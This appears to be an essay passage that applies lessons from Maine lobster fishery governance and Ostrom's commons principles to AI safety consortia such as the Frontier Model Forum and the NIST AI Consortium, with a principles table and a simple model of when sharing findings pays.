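The anthropologist James Acheson, who studied this fishery for decades, wrote that government biologists mostly worried that people were catching too many lobsters, while many fishers thought the size of the stock depended more on water temperature, predators and natural cycles. *Capturing the Commons*, his book, describes fishers and scientists who came to share a conservation ethic but often disagreed about how to conserve lobsters and about the quality of the science.

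Fishers and biologists could still agree on several rules. Fishers must throw back egg-bearing females and lobsters below a minimum size, and their traps must have vents that let small lobsters escape. A biologist could support the minimum size because it lets more lobsters breed, and a fisher could support it because a small lobster will be worth more next year. Vents protect young lobsters from injury and save fishers from sorting them. These reasons are compatible with either view of what drives the stock.

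Both sides also had some power over the result. According to Acheson and colleagues, several of the ideas came from scientists, but none became law until a strong faction of the industry supported it. The University of Maine's *Lobster Management Subject of New Book by UMaine Anthropologist* reports that the industry lobbied for many of these rules.

Agreement was weaker on other measures. Fishers can cut a V-shaped notch in the tail of an egg-bearing female, and nobody may ever land a notched lobster. Thousands of fishers do this voluntarily, which Acheson and Gardner (2011) found hard to explain, since the fisher who cuts the notch gives up a future catch and everyone shares the benefit. Many university scientists think notching works, but government biologists were more doubtful and often preferred to raise the minimum size, which many fishers opposed. The argument continues, and in January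 2025 Maine's fisheries commissioner dropped a planned increase in the minimum size after fishers protested, although surveys had found fewer young lobsters.

The fiercest disputes were among the fishers, over trap limits, and had little to do with biology. Most wanted a limit, but 600 traps was a lot in eastern Maine, while fishers in Casco Bay commonly used more than 1,800. Seventeen legislatures considered trap limits between 1956 and 1995 without solving the problem. A 1995 law then allowed fishers to vote on the limit for their own zone of the coast, and by the summer of 1998 all seven zones had chosen 600 or 800.

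Each solution caused another dispute. The trap limits forced people with many traps to cut back but let those with few add more, so the total number of traps rose. The larger operators then pushed for limits on new fishers. Those limits made the boundaries between zones matter much more, and all seven zones got into boundary disputes. Acheson and colleagues still judged the law a success, because the zones had broken a stalemate that had lasted several decades and kept dealing with new problems.

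Members of an AI consortium may similarly agree on the format of a test without sharing a theory of AI risk, then argue over how much staff time or computing power each should contribute.

Maine's lobster catches do not prove that the rules worked. *Fishing failure and success in the Gulf of Maine* (Acheson and Gardner, 2014) reports that annual landings rose from 5.5 million pounds in 1933 to more than 50 million after 2000. It suggests that conservation helped, but warmer water and a shortage of the large fish that eat young lobsters may have helped too. Catches have fallen since peaking in 2016.

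The comparison with cod, haddock and similar fish in the same waters is more useful. Those stocks collapsed despite 35 years of management. Crews from different regions often did not know one another, used different gear and belonged to rival lobbying groups, and an early quota failed partly because many crews cheated. But overfishing by foreign fleets and government loans for new boats also did damage, so we cannot blame the collapse on the crews' differences alone.

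### The principles applied to AI consortia

This table applies the principles to three bodies as of late 2026: the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the NIST AI Consortium and the international network of government AI institutes. The marks are judgments based on public information. They cover only the members of each body, and the first row covers only the membership boundary.

| Principle | FMF | NIST AI Consortium | Institutes' network |
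|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Met. It publishes criteria for joining | Met. Members sign an agreement and name everyone who takes part | Met. Only government institutes belong |
| Fair costs | Unknown. Nobody outside can see who contributes findings | Unknown. NIST has not published what members give or receive | Partly met. Each government pays for its own institute, but all can use the results |
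| A say in the rules | Met. Member firms sit on the board | Unmet. NIST changed the scope and required members to accept | Met. No institute can impose a rule on the others |
| Accountable monitoring | Unknown. It has not explained how it would catch a firm that broke the sharing agreement | Partly met. NIST checks what members say publicly, but answers to the government | Partly met. Joint tests let institutes compare their work, but taking part is voluntary |
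| Graduated sanctions | Unknown. It has published no penalties | Unknown. Losing one's place is the only likely penalty in public view | Unmet. No institute can penalise another |
| Cheap ways to settle conflicts | Partly met. The board can decide, but a minority can lose every vote | Partly met. NIST can decide quickly, but may itself be a party to the dispute | Unknown. No procedure is public |
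| Right to organise | Partly met. Competition law limits what rivals can agree | Unmet. NIST sets the terms | Partly met. Each government can change its institute's mandate |
| Nested layers | Partly met. Members also work through other bodies, without a settled division of labour | Met. Six task groups each have their own work | Met. National institutes lead separate parts of the joint tests |

The Frontier Model Forum does well on the features that outsiders can assess. They can't assess three others, including fair costs and accountable monitoring, the two features that best separated success from failure in the cases that Cox and colleagues coded. The Forum may have good arrangements for both, but only its members can tell.

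NIST's consortium could survive without meeting these two of Ostrom's principles. Ostrom was explaining how self-governing groups survive, and a government agency can keep a consortium going for as long as it has the money and the interest. But the members' cooperation may be shallower if they had no part in making the rules.

Clear boundaries also help less than the first row suggests. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes how a group of Mexican divers set up their own marine reserves in the Gulf of California, and shellfish numbers recovered. The arrangement broke down after outsiders came to poach and the authorities did not stop them. The FMF can likewise keep a careless developer out of its meetings, but it can't stop that developer from building a dangerous model.

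### Where the comparison breaks down

Groups tend to manage a resource better when they depend on it, and the threat of expulsion works only on members who would miss belonging. Fishers who abandon a fishery may lose their income, but a company that leaves a research consortium keeps its models, staff and customers.

A simple model shows how cheap exit and weak monitoring combine. Suppose a member that shares its findings gains 1 unit a month. A member that secretly withholds its own findings gains 3 units a month for *T* months, until the others notice and expel it. After that it gains *e* units a month elsewhere. If each month's gain counts for a fraction *p* of the previous month's, sharing pays when:

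*p*ᵀ ≥ 2 ÷ (3 − *e*)

The table gives the lowest value of *p* at which sharing is worthwhile.

| What an expelled member gains elsewhere | Others notice after one month | Others notice after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Half a unit a month | 0.80 | 0.96 |

At 0.67, a gain a year away is worth less than 1% of the same gain today, so even a very impatient member would share. At 0.96, a member would share only if a gain a year away were worth almost two-thirds as much as one today. If an expelled member could do just as well elsewhere (*e* = 1), sharing would never be worthwhile.

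Companies may depend on one another more than this model assumes. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, partly because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor thought this kind of mutual vulnerability was the real reason Ostrom's successful groups held together. AI developers might feel similarly vulnerable after a disaster, but a company that expects a rival to get all the blame has less reason to cooperate.

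AI developers are also harder to monitor than farmers who share a canal. Farmers can often see when a neighbour takes too much water, and in one Peruvian system they irrigate one section of land at a time, which makes it easy for everyone to watch. An AI developer decides who can see its unreleased models and records, so it controls much of the evidence an inspector would need. Even government testers may not get access, as happened to the British institute with Claude Mythos 5.1. A consortium could make access a condition of membership, but members with little to lose by leaving might then leave.

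Fishers who take too many lobsters will eventually have fewer to catch, so self-interest gives them some reason to stop. But if AI developers skip a safety test, much of the harm could fall on people who have never used their products. A consortium could satisfy all eight principles for its members and still do little for anyone else. The principles would even help a cartel, which needs clear membership, fair quotas, and a way to catch and punish members that cheat.

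Outsiders therefore need some way to influence the rules. The urea cycle consortium involved patient groups because its funder required it to. An AI consortium's funders could likewise require it to include people who bear the risks, though it is much harder to decide who should speak for the general public than for patients with one rare disease.
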